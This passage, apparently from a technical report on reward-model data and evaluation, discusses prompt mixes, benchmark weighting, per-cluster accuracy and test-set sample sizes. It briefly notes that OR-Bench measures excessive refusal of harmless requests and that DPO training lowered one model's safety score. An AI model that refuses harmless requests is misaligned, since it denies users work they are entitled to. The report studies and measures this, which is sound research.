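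These tests affect how a developer should choose a preference dataset, although they don't change the dataset itself. If reinforcement learning will include many maths prompts, the reward model has to be reliable on them, whatever their share of current traffic. The target distribution for the reward model should therefore include the prompts planned for reinforcement learning.

For reinforcement learning, the Olmo team chose roughly equal numbers of prompts from four areas. In the reasoning version, instruction following and maths each supplied 29% of the prompts, coding 22% and general chat 20%. Training on instruction following alone raised scores on that skill but lowered chat scores, while training on the mixed set improved instruction following without lowering chat scores. The rewards in these runs came from automatic checks or a judge model, so the result applies to choosing prompts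 for training the language model, not for training a reward model.

### How test weights change the winner

As with the Tülu 3 results, the weights in a test can decide which sampling rule looks better. The overall score is

score = Σ_k t_k a_k

where a_k is accuracy in cluster k and t_k is the weight that the test gives it. A test that averages clusters equally sets t_k = 1/K, and one that follows use sets t_k = γ_k. In the running example with p = 0.5, these two tests rank the same reward models in opposite orders.

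| Training sample | Average error, clusters weighted equally | Average error, weighted by traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-proportional | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Cluster-uniform | 2.0% | 2.0% |

More generally, if all clusters are equally hard to learn and a test weights them equally, the learning rule with t_k in place of γ_k gives each cluster an equal share for any p.

RewardBench weights its four broad categories equally, which favours training data balanced across those categories, but such data isn't necessarily balanced across 400 topics. Wang and colleagues list RewardBench scores for their own 70-billion-parameter model and for RLHFlow, another reward model. Suppose a developer's traffic were 70% ordinary chat, 15% difficult chat, 5% safety and 10% reasoning.

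| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Equal weights | Traffic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 89.7 |
| RLHFlow | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 87.1 | 92.6 |

The HelpSteer2 model scores higher than the other model with equal weights but lower with these traffic weights. The traffic weights are also appropriate only if RewardBench's chat tasks resemble users' chats, which they may not.

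*STAGE* weights its 16 tests equally, which gives two related tests a large influence on the average. Its main method averaged 44.8, compared with 39.3 for the best alternative. The two related tests come from OR-Bench, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. On the harder one, the method scored 63.9 and the alternative 5.5. Without those two tests, the method would average 40.3 and the alternative 40.7. The gain has value because excessive refusal is a real problem, but a developer who weighted the tests by use could reach a different conclusion.

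Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train a model on Chatbot Arena conversations from 2023. Its instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 50.8, but its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3. If only these two scores were averaged, the trained model would have the higher average whenever safety had less than about 21% of the weight. Safety prompts would make up far less than that of most traffic, so weighting by traffic would hide a serious loss of safety unless the developer also weighted errors by the harm they do.

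The simplest remedy is to report accuracy for each cluster before averaging. Readers can then apply their own weights, just as post-stratification reweights a sample.

### How many test comparisons each cluster needs

Reporting accuracy by cluster requires many more test items than reporting one average. If a reward model is right on a fraction a of m comparisons, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a) / m)

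With 100 comparisons and 75% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 84%. A traffic-proportional test set of 10,000 comparisons would contain only 100 from cluster 4 and might not reveal a substantial failure there.

Testing two reward models on the same comparisons gives a more precise estimate of the gap in their accuracy than testing them on separate samples, because only the comparisons that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If this happens on a fraction d of m comparisons, the standard error of the gap is about √(d/m). With d = 10%, detecting a five-point gap at two standard errors takes about 160 comparisons, whereas separate samples would require about 600 for each model. At 160 comparisons per cluster, testing 400 clusters would take 64,000 comparisons,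 more than six times the training budget in the running example, so developers will usually have to combine clusters into a few dozen subjects and test those.

Wrong labels in the test set make accuracy gaps between models harder to detect. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, and the errors don't depend on which model is right, the measured gap is 1 − 2e times the true one. With 20% wrong labels, a five-point gap shrinks to three points, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many comparisons. The problem is worst in subjects where annotators often disagree, so test items in those subjects need several annotators each.

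Repeated prompts also make accuracy estimates less precise. Logs from sites such as Chatbot Arena contain many trivial prompts such as "hi". Suppose 100 of 2,000 test comparisons use the same greeting, and a reward model gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is then 2.4 points instead of 1.0, the same as for a test with about 340 independent comparisons. The loss of precision is smaller when the answers vary.

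Deduplicating the test set improves precision but gives greetings almost no weight. That is probably acceptable for a reward model, because small differences between replies to "hi" matter little. But if many people send the same question about a medicine after a product recall, the repetition is a sign that the question matters, and the developer should collect several different pairs of answers to it.

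None of these experiments trains two reward models that differ only in whether their prompts come equally from clusters or in proportion to traffic. Such a test would not need to be large. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as in the earlier calculation, switching the running example to the uniform rule would lower average accuracy by 0.9 points and raise accuracy in cluster 4 by 4.8 points. If the two models disagree on 10% of items, detecting the drop in average accuracy would take about 4,900 test comparisons drawn from traffic, and detecting the gain in cluster 4 would take about 170 from that cluster. At $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, the test labels would cost between about $500 and $3,600. The developer would also need two training sets of 10,000 comparisons and several training runs on each, to separate the effect of the mix from random variation between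 runs.
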